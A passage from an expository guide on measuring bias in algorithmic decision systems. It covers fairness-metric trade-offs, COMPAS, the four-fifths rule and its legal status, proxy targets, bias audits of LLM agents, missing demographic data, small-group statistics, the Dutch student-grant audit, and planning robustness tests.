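Let *p* be the group's base rate and *n* its size. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of true cases the system flags, or 1 minus the false negative rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, or 1 minus the false discovery rate.

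1. The group contains *pn* true cases, so TP = TPR × *pn*.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The false positive rate (FPR) divides FP by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who should not be flagged.

Substituting the first two lines into the third, *n* cancels out:

FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 10%. For group B it is 0.111 × 1.125 × 0.8, also 10%. The equation holds for any system that flags people. Chouldechova applied it to bias testing and concluded that if the first factor differs between two groups, at least one of the other quantities must differ too.

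Suppose the office wants to lower group B's false discovery rate to group A's 33% while still catching 80 of B's 100 errors. The system can then wrongly flag only 40 people in group B instead of 90. An honest applicant's risk of being wrongly flagged falls to 4.4% in B but stays at 10% in A, so equalizing the false discovery rates makes the false positive rates unequal. If the office also wants to keep the false positive rate at 10% in both groups, the equation implies that the system must catch 180% of B's errors, which is impossible.

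The office could instead equalise the false discovery and false positive rates and let the miss rates differ. A system that caught 40% of the errors in A and 90% of those in B, and wrongly flagged 5% of the correct applications in each, would have a false discovery rate of 33% in both groups. But it would miss 60% of the errors in A and only 10% of those in B. In this example the office can equalise any two of the three rates, but not all three at once.

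The best-known dispute of this kind was over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016, ProPublica journalists found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova checked the records of 6,150 people scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and confirmed both sides' figures. Within two years, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If the label is equally reliable for both groups and identifies the same share of reoffenders in each, those base rates alone make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Critics had objected that ProPublica counted too many people as high-risk, but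 the gap in false positive rates was also large with a stricter cutoff.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated in each group, people who truly have the property receive the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't have it. A score can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. This is true however the score is computed, so a caseworker who estimates risks from experience faces the same limit as a machine.

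Equal base rates make it possible for a system to satisfy every condition but don't ensure that it does, and a system can satisfy them all by giving everybody the same useless score. Nearly equal base rates leave only a small conflict. If 11% of one group and 10% of another have errors, a system that catches 80% of the errors in each group with a false discovery rate of 33% has false positive rates of 4.9% and 4.4%. An organisation that claims a large gap is mathematically unavoidable should therefore have to publish its base rates and explain how it measured them, since records of arrests or discovered errors depend partly on whom the authorities watched.

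### Choosing by the harm an error does

If being flagged harms people, the assessor should start with those the system flags wrongly. The false positive rate is the chance that an honest applicant is flagged, so it suits an office worried about deterring people who are entitled to help. The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people who have done nothing wrong, and it matters more when the office acts on a flag before checking it. In group B, 90 of the 170 flagged families have done nothing wrong, so it is very hard to justify stopping their payments for six weeks while the office investigates.

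The false positive share measures the burden on a whole group, here 80 families in A and 90 in B. The office can compute it without a random sample, but the share falls automatically when the office investigates fewer people. Amsterdam faced this choice of measure when it tested a model for screening welfare applications.

When a system flags people for help, false negatives are usually more harmful than false positives. For example, if a system offers extra training to people at risk of long-term unemployment, including someone who would have found a job anyway does little harm, but overlooking someone who needed the training may do considerable harm.

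A model's effects on different groups can depend greatly on how its predictions are used. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) models long-term unemployment from German administrative records and compares three policies for using the predictions: help the 10% of job seekers at highest risk, the 25% at highest risk, or the middle 50%. The consequences for women and for people without German citizenship differed greatly between policies. In Austria, a similar model predicted lower chances of finding work quickly for women. Concentrating help on people with poor prospects would therefore have favoured women, while concentrating it on people with middling prospects, as Austria's agency chose to do, could have passed them over. The model was about 80% accurate for both women and men, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed these effects.

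Research reviewed by Kern and colleagues found that the Flemish public employment service's model wrongly labelled migrants, older people and disabled people as high-risk more often than others. The model was more accurate than a simple rule but had a larger gap in errors between groups, which a stricter cutoff narrowed. How bad the gap is depends on what the label leads to. If people labelled high-risk are offered a training course, migrants get more courses than they need. The same false positive rate does serious harm if the label convinces caseworkers that someone can't be helped.

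Comparing selection rates makes sense where nobody can find out who was wrongly rejected. An employer never learns how well the rejected candidates would have done, so it can't compute a false negative rate. Calibration is the better choice when a person reads the score and weighs it against other evidence, as a judge or doctor might. If a score of 30% corresponds to different actual outcome rates in two groups, a reader who knows this has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

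Many systems harm people through both false alarms and missed cases, and somebody has to decide how to weigh the two. For tools that predict reoffending, Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. A range that wide could justify almost any cutoff, so it would be more honest for the organisation to state its own weighting and let the people affected dispute it.

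The organisation should also choose its measures before it sees the results. The system in the example passes on false positive and false negative rates but looks poor on false discovery rates, so an office that computed all three first could publish whichever made the system look best. NIST's *Measure*, part of the US standards institute's guidance on managing AI risks, recommends that organisations record how they selected their metrics, including those they considered but did not use. This record makes selective reporting easier to catch, provided the organisation fills it in honestly.

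### The four-fifths rule and its critics

The four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, is more flexible than people often assume. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), agencies will "generally" regard a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. A smaller difference can count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers.

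Even a clear failure on a measure of bias does not by itself decide a case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, describes the procedure. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer can then defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

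Software can easily compute the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, but it can't easily reproduce the legal argument around it. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize AI researchers for taking this one part of the law, naming it the "disparate impact" metric and building it into popular fairness toolkits. In their view, the metric acquired a moral weight that the original rule never had. A developer may conclude that a tool is lawful if its ratio is above 0.8 and unlawful if it is below, but the ratio alone can't establish either.

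*An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule*, published soon after the rule was introduced, found that it can produce large errors in both directions, indicating an impact where the groups have the same underlying chances and missing one where they don't. If a small firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.6, which fails, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8, which passes. In a large firm, the rule can miss a real difference. If a hiring tool shortlists 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio of 0.84 passes, yet chance would almost never produce a gap of 800 people between groups with equal prospects.

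A significance test, which measures how often chance alone would produce such a gap, flags the large firm. But with 100,000 applicants in each group, it would also flag a tool that shortlists 50% of men and 49% of women. US courts have used both the ratio and the significance test, which can give opposite answers in the same case. An assessor has good reason to report both, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and the test indicates whether the gap is likely to be real.

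The strongest defence of the four-fifths rule is that it is an easy way to decide where to look for bias. An employer needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group, which it can count every month for every job. It doesn't have to know who would have been a good employee. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact* (2004), a review, finds many ambiguities in how people define and apply the rule, but acknowledges that it is intuitively appealing and its arithmetic is simple. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, used the rule in the same way in its guidance on AI. Duane Morris (2024), a law firm, describes the rule in that guidance as a general rule of thumb. This defence works as long as employers investigate bad ratios and don't take a good ratio as a reason to stop all inquiry.

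The newest objection came on 9 June 2026, when the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the 1978 guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow employers to be held liable for unequal effects regardless of intent. It argued that almost every hiring criterion affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will adjust their decisions by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, whose fire department discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters did better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was itself discrimination, because the department lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case.

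The example is a good reason not to tune a hiring tool until its ratio reaches 0.8. It is a much weaker argument against measuring the ratio, since an employer can respond to a bad figure by checking whether the criterion predicts anything about the job. The opinion also objects that an employer often can't know whether its practices have an adverse impact until it runs the analysis, which brings race into the evaluation of nearly every practice. But the opinion accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so a prudent employer would still want to know its own figures.

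Federal agencies have begun to act on the opinion. In July, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the guidelines from federal hiring regulations. By October, the EEOC's proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that Congress wrote disparate-impact liability into Title VII in 1991, and neither a legal opinion nor the loss of the guidelines repeals a statute. New York City's requirement to report impact ratios is a separate city law. Employers may therefore lose the official federal threshold but still face lawsuits over the disparities it was meant to detect.

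### When the system predicts the wrong thing

Apart from selection rates and the impact ratio, every measure in the table compares the system's output with a recorded truth. If the record doesn't match what the organisation cares about, a system can score well on all of these comparisons and still treat people badly.

The standard example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) recounts the case, which researchers reported in *Science* in 2019. The algorithm predicted each patient's future health costs, a convenient measure because hospitals have good data on costs and sick people usually cost more. But health systems had spent less on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. The algorithm therefore gave Black patients lower scores than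 their health warranted, and they were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers estimated that a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

An audit could have missed this. A version that predicted costs perfectly would make no false positives or false negatives in either group when measured against costs, and its scores would be perfectly calibrated. Perfect prediction is also one of the exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues identified, so none of the measures would conflict. Yet this version would still rank a healthier white patient ahead of a sicker Black patient on whom the health system had spent less. Comparing selection rates could have raised a suspicion, but it couldn't have shown which group needed more care.

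The welfare office could make the same mistake with its own records. Suppose 10% of applications contain errors in each of two neighbourhoods, but investigators used to check half the files from the first and a quarter of those from the second. They would have recorded errors in 5% of applications from the first neighbourhood and 2.5% from the second. A model trained on those records would rate people in the first neighbourhood as twice as risky, and it would look accurate when tested against the same records. Checking a random sample of files from each neighbourhood would show that the difference came from how often investigators had checked.

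Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why the proxy stands for the social goal. The answers belong in a written assessment and should come before any calculation. They can also lead to a useful test, which is to take people with the same score and compare them on an outcome closer to the goal. In the health case, the researchers compared how sick patients with the same score were.

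A better target is rarely perfect. Counting diagnosed illnesses would measure need better than counting dollars spent, but a patient who can't afford to see a doctor has few diagnoses. Assessors can't avoid proxies, so they have to ask whom a given proxy undercounts and by how much.

### Measuring bias in generated text

Assessors of language models often have no recorded truth to compare the output with. If a model summarises a welfare file or plans someone's journey, two quite different answers may both be acceptable, so the assessor cannot count false positives. Where the text leads directly to a decision, such as whether to shortlist a candidate, the assessor can count the decisions and use the measures above. Otherwise, assessors usually keep the task fixed, change only the person's apparent group, and count how often a chosen feature of the answer changes. This is a comparison of selection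 rates, with the chosen feature treated as the "selection".

In 2025 Li and colleagues used this approach on language models acting as agents, and found that the agents' actions could show bias even when the models expressed little of it openly. Alexander, Li and colleagues extended it to everyday life in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026). They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write a scenario for each, with two reasonable options. In one scenario, the agent can give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. The model also created 20 personas for each race, gender identity or political ideology under study, and each persona chose an option. They measured bias with the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group's rate of choosing an option minus the lowest group's.

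Statistically significant differences appeared in 506 scenarios, which covered all 17 of the survey's areas of life. Some patterns recurred. Across 20 scenarios that offered a choice between formal and informal communication, Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian personas. Neither option is inherently better, but an agent that infers a user's preference from their race might text a childcare provider when the user would rather have a booking on record.

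The 506 cases do not show how common such bias is, because the researchers searched for scenarios that produce it. They discarded scenarios that produced little difference in an early check, and let the model rewrite failed ones up to three times. Still, chance can't explain most of the cases. The researchers tested 804 combinations of activity and group type, and even with four attempts at each, a 5% error rate would yield only about 150 false findings.

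A single difference between groups should be interpreted more cautiously. If each of six racial groups had 20 personas, and every persona was equally likely to choose either option, the gap between the highest and lowest groups would average about 28 percentage points by chance. An assessor who reports the largest gap between many small groups without a significance test like the one these researchers used will seem to find bias in almost any model.

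The measure may also mix stereotypes in the personas with stereotypes in their decisions. The model invented the personas' names, backgrounds and preferences. If it gave its conservative characters a dislike of computers, their later choice to fill in the census on paper reflects a stereotype in the character, and perhaps none in the decision. Both matter for a simulation of public opinion. For an agent that serves a real person, whose preferences the model did not invent, stereotyping in the decision is the relevant one to measure. An assessor can isolate it by changing only the group in an otherwise identical description.

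Alexander and colleagues then asked 500 US adults which of two cases more deserved a review, collecting 8,010 comparisons. The size of the gap between groups had little influence on the answers. People gave priority to cases with high stakes or broad relevance, and to those in which every persona in a group made the same choice. Of the 306 cases, a job interview ranked highest and bedtime reading lowest. These results are a reason not to rank problems in a language model by the size of the gap alone. But the participants were unreliable judges of stereotypes they believed, which they tended to excuse. When female personas were more likely than male ones to set off a siren on meeting a stranger, one participant objected that this made women look fearful, and another thought it realistic.

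In the welfare office, the assessor can choose what to count based on what is at stake for applicants. If a model summarises files for caseworkers, the assessor could run the same few hundred files through it twice, changing only the applicant's name, and count how often the summary mentions possible fraud or leaves out a fact in the applicant's favour. Another language model could do the counting cheaply, but it may share the first model's biases, so people should check a sample of its judgments for each group. The assessor should also follow some of the summaries through to the decision, because an omitted medical certificate that leads to a family losing its benefit matters more than a harsher adjective that no caseworker notices.

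## Measuring bias when group data are missing or groups are small

An assessor needs to know who belongs to each group before comparing them. A welfare office probably knows each applicant's age and sex, because its forms ask for them, but it may have no record of ethnicity or disability. Even with complete records, some groups may be so small that a single decision changes the result. Collecting more cases helps with small groups, but it doesn't help with missing data if the group is still unknown for the same share of people.

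### Why assessors lack group data

European privacy law restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, add that lawyers have not settled how these restrictions fit with the AI Act's exception for detecting bias. In other cases, the data are missing because the organisation never asked for them or people declined to answer. Outside auditors can often run the model but get no data from the organisation that uses it, according to Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Internal Data*.

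In the United States, tens of thousands of companies had to report the demographics of their workforce to the EEOC each year. The agency moved to end this in July 2026, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026), and voted to drop the requirement on 8 December, according to Associated Press' *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement for companies* (2026). The reports covered employees, so they never showed whom a hiring tool had rejected. But they gave employers a standard set of categories, which New York City's hiring rule, set out in DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), still uses to define its groups. (DCWP is the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.)

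The 1978 guidelines give employers another reason to keep records. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, agencies may infer adverse impact if an employer has kept no data and a group makes up a smaller share of its workforce than of the labour market. Employers will lose that reason too if the EEOC rescinds the guidelines.

### A child-welfare model that left out Indigenous status

Some developers deliberately leave out a protected characteristic, hoping to prevent the model from discriminating on it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, describe a case in which this failed. Their organisation, Eticas, audited a child-welfare model in 2019 and 2020 for an unnamed Latin American government. The model scores 3.9 million children using 280 variables from seven government sources, and suggests alerts for the 5% with the highest scores.

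The developers had excluded Indigenous status from the model, but Indigenous children still received higher predicted risk. Other children's predicted risk was 78% of theirs. Other variables probably acted as proxies for Indigenous status, since scores also rose as parents' education and the municipality's income fell. Someone monitoring the model with only its own variables could not have found the gap. The auditors therefore recommended recording Indigenous and migrant status for evaluation but keeping it out of the model.

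The model predicts whether the authorities will place children in a programme that involves separating them from their family. Like the welfare model trained on uneven checks, it may be reproducing how the authorities acted in the past. The gap doesn't prove that the model makes more mistakes about Indigenous children.

The audit also found that the model rated citizens as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate of foreign children, but many migrant children have no national identification number and are probably underrepresented in the records. The developers had excluded 16- and 17-year-olds, and children whose parents' information was missing, from both training and testing. The model still scored these children, although its performance for them was unknown.

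The developers' main reported result was a score of 0.94 for how well the model ranks people, where 1 is perfect. At the cutoff in use, however, the model missed 27% of the children whom the authorities later separated. The authorities separate about 3 in 1,000 children. Among 100,000 children, the model would flag 5,000 and catch about 220 of the 300 who are later separated. About 96% of the flagged children would therefore not be separated (the false discovery rate), though some of them may also have needed help. The institutions that commissioned the audit never released it, so the only source for these figures is the auditors' own anonymised account.

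### What it costs to fill the gap

Asking people directly gives the most accurate labels, but people who fear that their answer will count against them are likely to leave the question blank. The welfare office could reduce that fear by asking on a separate form after the decision and keeping the answers from caseworkers. Some people will still decline, and the assessor has to account for their missing answers.

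An organisation can instead send its records to a national statistics office, which matches them with its own data and returns totals for each group. This avoids the gaps that arise when people leave a form blank. But it requires a legal agreement and a secure place to process the data, and the office may withhold figures for very small groups. It is also limited to official categories, such as country of birth, which can differ from how people would describe their own ethnicity.

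Inferring a person's group from their surname or address is cheaper and works on old records. Ramineni and colleagues warn that such methods often introduce bias and legal concerns. Random mistakes make groups look more alike than they are. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a tool shortlists 40% of one and 60% of the other. If the inference assigns a fifth of each group to the other, the measured rates are 44% and 56%, and the impact ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.79. Mistakes that aren't random can exaggerate the gap. If a tool penalises foreign-sounding names, minority applicants with majority-sounding names do better, but the inference counts them as part of the majority.

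Finally, an assessor can search without group data for clusters of people whom the system treats unusually badly. These clusters are unlabelled, so someone then has to work out who is in them.

### Putting bounds on the answer

When some people's group labels are missing, an assessor can calculate the lowest and highest values a bias measure could take, depending on which groups those people belong to. Suppose a hiring tool shortlisted 20 of the 50 applicants known to belong to a minority and 100 of the 200 known to belong to the majority. The rates are 40% and 50%, so the reported impact ratio is 0.8. Another 30 applicants did not state their group.

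If all 30 belong to the minority, the minority's selection rate is 20/80 (25%) if the tool rejected them all and 50/80 (62.5%) if it shortlisted them all. Compared with the majority's 50%, the reported ratio is 0.8, but the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.25.

These bounds are extreme because they require everyone who didn't answer to belong to one group and to have had the same result. In one of DCWP's worked examples, a tool selects 18 of the 41 applicants known to be Native American, and 250 people have an unknown sex or ethnicity. The bounds on the Native American selection rate are 6% and 92%, but the rate could reach either one only if all 250 of those people were Native American.

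An assessor usually also knows how many of the 30 applicants the tool shortlisted, because the employer can look this up without knowing their group. If it shortlisted 15, the ratio is lowest if all 15 rejected applicants belong to the minority and all 15 shortlisted applicants belong to the majority. The shortlisting rates are then 20/65 for the minority and 115/215 for the majority, a ratio of 0.58. The assessor might also assume that minority applicants are as common among the 30 as among the rest, in which case six of the 30 would belong to the minority.

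| What the assessor knows or assumes about the 30 | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| The tool shortlisted 15 | 0.58 | 1.16 |
| The tool shortlisted 15, and six belong to the minority | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| In each group, the tool treated them like the people who answered | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Auditors who drop people of unknown group and apply the result to everyone rely on the assumption in the last row, usually without stating it. The assumption may be reasonable, and the assessor can partly check it by comparing overall selection rates, which here are 50% for the 30 people of unknown group and 48% for everyone else. New York's rule requires employers to publish the number of people of unknown group but not how many of them the tool selected. Adding that figure would take almost no work and would let readers use the second row instead of the first.

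Ramineni and colleagues extend the method to cases where every label is missing. In their example, a bank knows its applicants' savings and occupations, and a census records occupation and ethnicity. If savings within each occupation don't depend on ethnicity, the bank can combine the two tables into one estimate. Without that assumption, it can compute the result for every population consistent with both tables, but the range of results is wide.

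In 25,000 simulated cases, the true impact ratio always fell inside the range, but the ranges were on average 1.8 wide, too wide to test for a threshold of 0.8. Using the average of each range as an estimate gave almost no error on average across the simulations, which Ramineni and colleagues take as evidence that the estimate is reasonable. But individual estimates typically missed by about 0.4 and the errors cancelled out, so accuracy across many simulations doesn't help an assessor judging one system. On real data, the simple assumption was almost exactly right for race in the COMPAS records but off by 0.05 for sex in a standard income dataset. Every possible ratio in the income data was below 0.8, however, so with a similar result the bank would know its ratio was below the threshold without any labels.

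### Sampling error in small groups

Now suppose no labels are missing, and the tool shortlisted 20 of the 50 people in a group. The rate of 40% is exact for those 50, but it is an estimate of how the tool will treat similar people in future. The standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, on either side of 40%, so it runs from 26% to 54%. Halving its width would take four times as many people.

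If the tool shortlisted 100 of 200 people in the comparison group, the interval for the impact ratio runs from about 0.55 to 1.15, so the reported 0.8 could reflect a serious disparity or none at all. Any missing labels add further uncertainty.

The usual formula is unreliable for very small groups, where one decision can change the ratio sharply, as with the firm that hired 3 of 10 women. One decision can also change the benchmark, because the rule compares each group with the one that has the highest rate, which will often be a small group whose rate is high by chance. In another of DCWP's examples, three of the four Pacific Islander men score above the median, which ties them with Hispanic men for the highest rate. If the fourth had also scored above the median, every other group's ratio would fall by a quarter.

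### Combined groups and multiple comparisons

A system can treat women and young people acceptably on average but still do badly for young women. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report this for Robot Laura, a tool that predicts which patients in Brazilian hospitals will deteriorate. In the 2,874 records that Eticas examined, 67.9% of the tool's alerts for men aged 18 to 39 were correct, compared with 39.3% for women of that age. The tool was also more likely to miss deterioration in those women. This second finding is less certain because, if about half the records were women's, the reported rates imply that the tool missed deterioration in only about ten women of all ages.

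Combining characteristics also multiplies the number of comparisons. New York's rule requires figures for 2 sexes, 7 ethnic groups and 14 combinations of the two. If an auditor ran an independent significance test at the 5% level on each of the 14 combinations, an unbiased tool would have a 51% chance of failing at least one test.

The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.36%. But it also makes real differences easier to miss, because the interval for the group of 50 widens from 14 points to 20. A better plan is to choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat any other difference as something to test on new data.

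Allowing a verdict of "inconclusive", besides pass and fail, also helps. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) examines a tool for deciding whether a health insurer will cover a treatment. The evaluation accepts differences in error rates of up to 5 percentage points and labels a few results inconclusive. The confidence intervals were widest for race and ethnicity. An assessor would need about 370 people in a group just to measure a rate of 40% to within 5 points.

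### Dropping groups below 2%

New York's rule lets auditors exclude from the impact ratios any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must still publish the group's size, its selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding it. According to *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023), the exclusion is consistent with the federal guidelines.

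*What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) recommends that the city remove it. Both authors work for Eticas, which sells audits under the law. According to the paper's census figures, eight combinations of sex and ethnicity, including Native American and Pacific Islander men and women, each make up less than 2% of the city's population. Together they include about 346,000 people, roughly 5% of the total.

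The objection is sound, but the rule has a more basic flaw. It is based on a group's share of the applicants, while the reliability of a rate depends on the number of people in the group. Among 100,000 applicants, an auditor may drop a group of 1,900, even though its selection rate is accurate to about 2 percentage points. Yet the auditor must include the four Pacific Islander men in DCWP's example, because they are 2.4% of a pool of 168. A minimum count would be better, although it would also exclude some groups. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used a minimum of 25 people in tests on US census data and lost, on average, about 6 of 18 combinations of race and sex.

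Another option is to wait for more data. The Code of Federal Regulations allows evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the procedure elsewhere, when an employer's own numbers are too small. Waiting works for a small group only if the tool stays much the same throughout.

### The Dutch student-grant audit

From 2012 to 2023, the Dutch education agency DUO used a risk profile to help choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The profile scored more than 350,000 students, with higher scores for those who were younger, were in vocational education or lived close to their parents. It did not use ethnicity, but it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background. In 2024 the government apologised and announced €61 million in compensation.

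DUO held no data on its students' origins. It asked Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, for the number of students with each background. The non-profit Algorithm Audit used these totals in a first audit. The statistics office rounded its figures to the nearest ten and published nothing about groups smaller than ten.

Totals were enough because the profile was simple. Its categories for education, age and distance form only 160 combinations, and every student with the same combination gets the same score. An auditor who knows how many students with each combination have a non-European background can therefore calculate how often the profile flags them, apart from rounding, without seeing individual records. This would not work for the child-welfare model's 280 variables, because almost every child would have a different combination.

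Holstege and colleagues then audited the profile again to see whether a clustering tool could find the problem without the data on origins. They used 214,599 students from 2014, leaving out those whose risk category was unknown. The tool works as follows:

1. It starts with all the students in one cluster.
2. It finds the cluster in which the high-risk label varies most and splits it in two, keeping students with similar characteristics together.
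3. It repeats this until further splits would make the clusters too small.
4. It tests whether the high-risk rate in each cluster differs from the rate among everyone else, using the 20% of students it had set aside at the start.

The last step matters because a program that searches for an unusual cluster will find one even in random data. Holstege and colleagues added the separate test sample and a Bonferroni correction to an existing method, and showed that the two additions together prevent these false findings.

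| Cluster | Students | Labelled high-risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|
| University students, mostly living far from their parents | 56,354 | 3% | 10% |
| Mostly students in higher professional education | 123,203 | 19% | 17% |
| More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 35,042 | 50% | 41% |

The cluster with the most high-risk labels also had the largest share of students with a non-European background, so the tool flagged a relevant group. However, it grouped students by the same three characteristics that the profile used to score them, so it largely reproduced the profile's rules, which anyone could have read. It could not show that the third cluster had an unusual ethnic make-up, which the auditors learned from Statistics Netherlands. By their estimates, that cluster contains only about 35% of the students with a non-European background. The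 tool would be more useful for a complex model whose rules nobody can read, where it could help auditors decide which groups to ask a statistics office about.

The audit compared how often the profile labelled students high-risk, not how often those labels were correct. DUO had reviewed only 3,179 cases by hand, too few to calculate error rates for the whole population. European law could still have allowed the difference in rates if the profile was an appropriate and necessary way to pursue a legitimate aim. No clustering tool can determine whether the profile met that legal test.

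### Nine things an audit should disclose

Tomar proposes a list of nine disclosures for fairness audits with incomplete group data:

| Field | What the audit should report |
|---|---|
| 1. Candidates | Every method for reducing bias that it could have recommended |
| 2. Selection rule | How it chose between them, including how much accuracy it was willing to lose |
| 3. Identical candidates | Which methods produced the same predictions |
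| 4. Rerun baseline | How much the results change when the auditor repeats the audit with all labels present |
| 5. Availability | How many people have a known group and how many do not |
| 6. Pattern of missing data | Whether labels are missing more often for some groups |
| 7. Combined groups | Gaps between combinations such as race and sex, beside those for each alone |
| 8. Worst-off group | The lowest accuracy for any group, beside the overall accuracy |
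| 9. Identity of that group | Which group is worst off, and how often this changes between reruns |

The list comes from experiments on US census survey data, with four tasks such as predicting whether someone has a job. In each experiment, a simulated audit compared an ordinary model with four methods for reducing bias and recommended one of the five. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods, and the recommendation changed in 37.3% of cases. Repeating the audit with complete labels and different random choices changed it in 53.8% of cases, so the 37.3% doesn't show that missing labels caused the changes. Hiding every label changed the recommendation in 60.2% of cases, mostly because two of the methods then became identical to the ordinary model. Counting those three as one option reduced this to 43.7%.

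One method sets a different cutoff for each group to equalise their error rates. When it narrowed a gap by race or sex, it made things worse for combined groups 94.2% of the time, compared with 55% for ordinary reruns. However, an auditor following Tomar's selection rule would have rejected almost all of these cases because they lost too much accuracy. Among the few acceptable cases, the figure was 61.7%, too close to 55% to count as a real difference. On average, the method reduced accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and for the worst-off combined group, so it narrowed gaps largely by making results less accurate for everyone.

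Tomar concludes that missing labels matter less than publishing a rate without the baseline needed to interpret it. The experiments support this only for the choice between methods. Tomar hid the labels from the methods but used all of them to measure the results, which a real auditor with missing data can't do. The experiments therefore don't show how far missing labels distort the measured gap, which the bounds address.

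The baselines are still worth reporting, and the list takes little work to follow. New York's rule already requires some of it, including the number of unknowns and the figures for combined groups. But the first four fields are mainly useful for audits that choose between several methods, and none of the nine fields is a confidence interval. The welfare office, which has one system to assess, could skip those four and publish each group's size, the confidence interval around its rate, and how often the system flagged people whose group is unknown.

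## Testing robustness before deployment

Even a precise bias measurement describes only the people in the test data. The welfare office will use its system on next year's applicants, who may come from a different industry, fill in a redesigned form or write in another dialect. Robustness is performance that holds when the inputs, users or conditions differ from those in the original test. Nobody can test every change, so an assessor has to guess which ones are likely and test those before launch.

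*Automated Quantitative Impact Assessment Framework for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wei and Chen, 2026) says the ISO standards on impact assessment give little help with testing robustness before deployment because they lack quantitative methods.

### Planning the tests

The assessor lists the changes the office expects, builds a test for each and sets a pass mark before running anything. The report then gives the result for the worst-affected group beside the average. A plan for the welfare office might look like this, with invented pass marks:

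| Expected change | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| A neighbouring city joins the scheme | Score 1,000 of its past applications, which staff have checked in full | Catches at least 55% of errors and flags at most 12% of correct applications |
| Blurred payslips and blank fields | Damage 500 clean files in ways that staff have seen before | The flag changes in at most 2% of files |
| Informal or dialect wording | Ask local people to rewrite 300 answers without changing the facts | The flag changes in at most 2% of files |
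| The same file arrives twice | Run 300 files five times each | No file gets both outcomes |
| The document reader makes a mistake | Plant known misreadings and follow them to the decision | Caseworkers catch at least 95% before a payment stops |

Setting pass marks late encourages selective reporting, just as choosing measures late does. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a testing scheme for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks), therefore sets minimum results before the runs begin. NIST also recommends planning how to correct the system if its performance falls outside the limits.

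The pass mark should depend partly on who checks the output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable working alone. They combine several measures into an overall score but leave safety out of it, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. The financial scheme keeps all its measures separate, which seems better for an impact assessment because handling blurred payslips well doesn't make up for mishandling dialect.

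### Another site or a later period

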